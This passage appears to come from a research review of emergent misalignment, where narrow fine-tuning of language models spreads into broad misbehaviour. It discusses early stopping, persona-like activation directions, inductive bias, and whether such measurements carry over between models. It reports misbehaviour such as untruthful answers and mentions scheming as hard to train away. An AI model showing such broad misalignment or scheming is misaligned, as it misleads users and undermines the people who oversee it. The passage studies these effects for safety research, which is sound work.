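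Misalignment also appeared late. In the runs that became misaligned, models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before the difference became significant. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task.

This fits poorly with the explanation based on unconditional behaviour. In the two-weight model, gradient descent learns the constant faster than the conditional part whenever $s$ is below 1, so general misbehaviour should appear early. It may have been present early but at too low a level to detect, since Schreiber and Goldstein tested for a significant difference using 720 completions per model. Their data also differ from the bad medical advice used by Soligo and colleagues. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on medical data, the correlation between model size and misalignment was stronger, and early stopping avoided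 the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

Models may not always learn general misbehaviour from the bad examples they are trained on. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that the misbehaviour may be entangled with catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases the effects of earlier training, here the training that made the model safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and records capability, coherence and refusals as well as misalignment.

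Nadaf's experiments suggest that the breadth comes at least partly from structure the model already had. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical responses, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects. Blocking these shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. However, blocking the shared directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment.

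### Whether "inductive bias" is the right level

In November 2025 Daniel Tan, who studies emergent misalignment, published *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*. He proposed collecting many tests like this one, each pairing a narrow training signal with an evaluation of a broader trait, and seeing how changes in training affect the results. He hoped this work could lead models to learn aligned behaviour by default, since scheming is hard to select against in training based on behaviour alone.

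A commenter objected that research on inductive bias generally concerns a much lower level of abstraction than ideas like scheming, and asked whether Tan meant "inductive bias" as a metaphor or thought that high-level properties could be expressed in low-level terms. Tan agreed that the levels differ and said this was why he tried to avoid the term, preferring "generalization propensity". He wanted an empirical science of the high-level traits themselves, though one consistent with theories of simpler phenomena. He thought the starting state was an important low-level factor, because a model may learn a policy more easily if it already has circuitry it can reuse.

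Inductive bias, in the general sense, includes preferences between behaviours as well as between frequencies. The exchange leaves open whether a theory about one can predict results about the other. Researchers can test for preferences without knowing this, but their results are then hard to extend to untested models.

### Whether the measurements carry over

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should predict a model's properties before training, as scaling laws already do for its loss. They warn that even high-level findings can change with the random seed, and that behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data.

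Fine-tuning results vary in this way. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one model and 92 of another with their originals. In many categories of misbehaviour, the variation between versions was larger than the average change, and on copyright both groups became safer on average. Results also depend on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein's test showed no consistent emergent misalignment in models below 200 billion parameters, so someone who tested only those models might have wrongly expected larger ones to be safe.

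Some measurements may carry over better than others. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that changing the optimiser matters less than changing the training data, at least for loss on familiar text. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will finally memorise. If the same is true of misbehaviour, developers would learn more about a large model by testing it partway through training than by testing a small one beforehand.

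A theory could do better if it predicted, from a model's size and training data, how broadly the model will generalise from narrow fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three kinds of explanation for emergent misalignment: a hidden persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process. It reports that the question is still open. Developers will have to repeat the measurement on each new model until one of these explanations correctly predicts the result for a model before anyone fine-tunes it.
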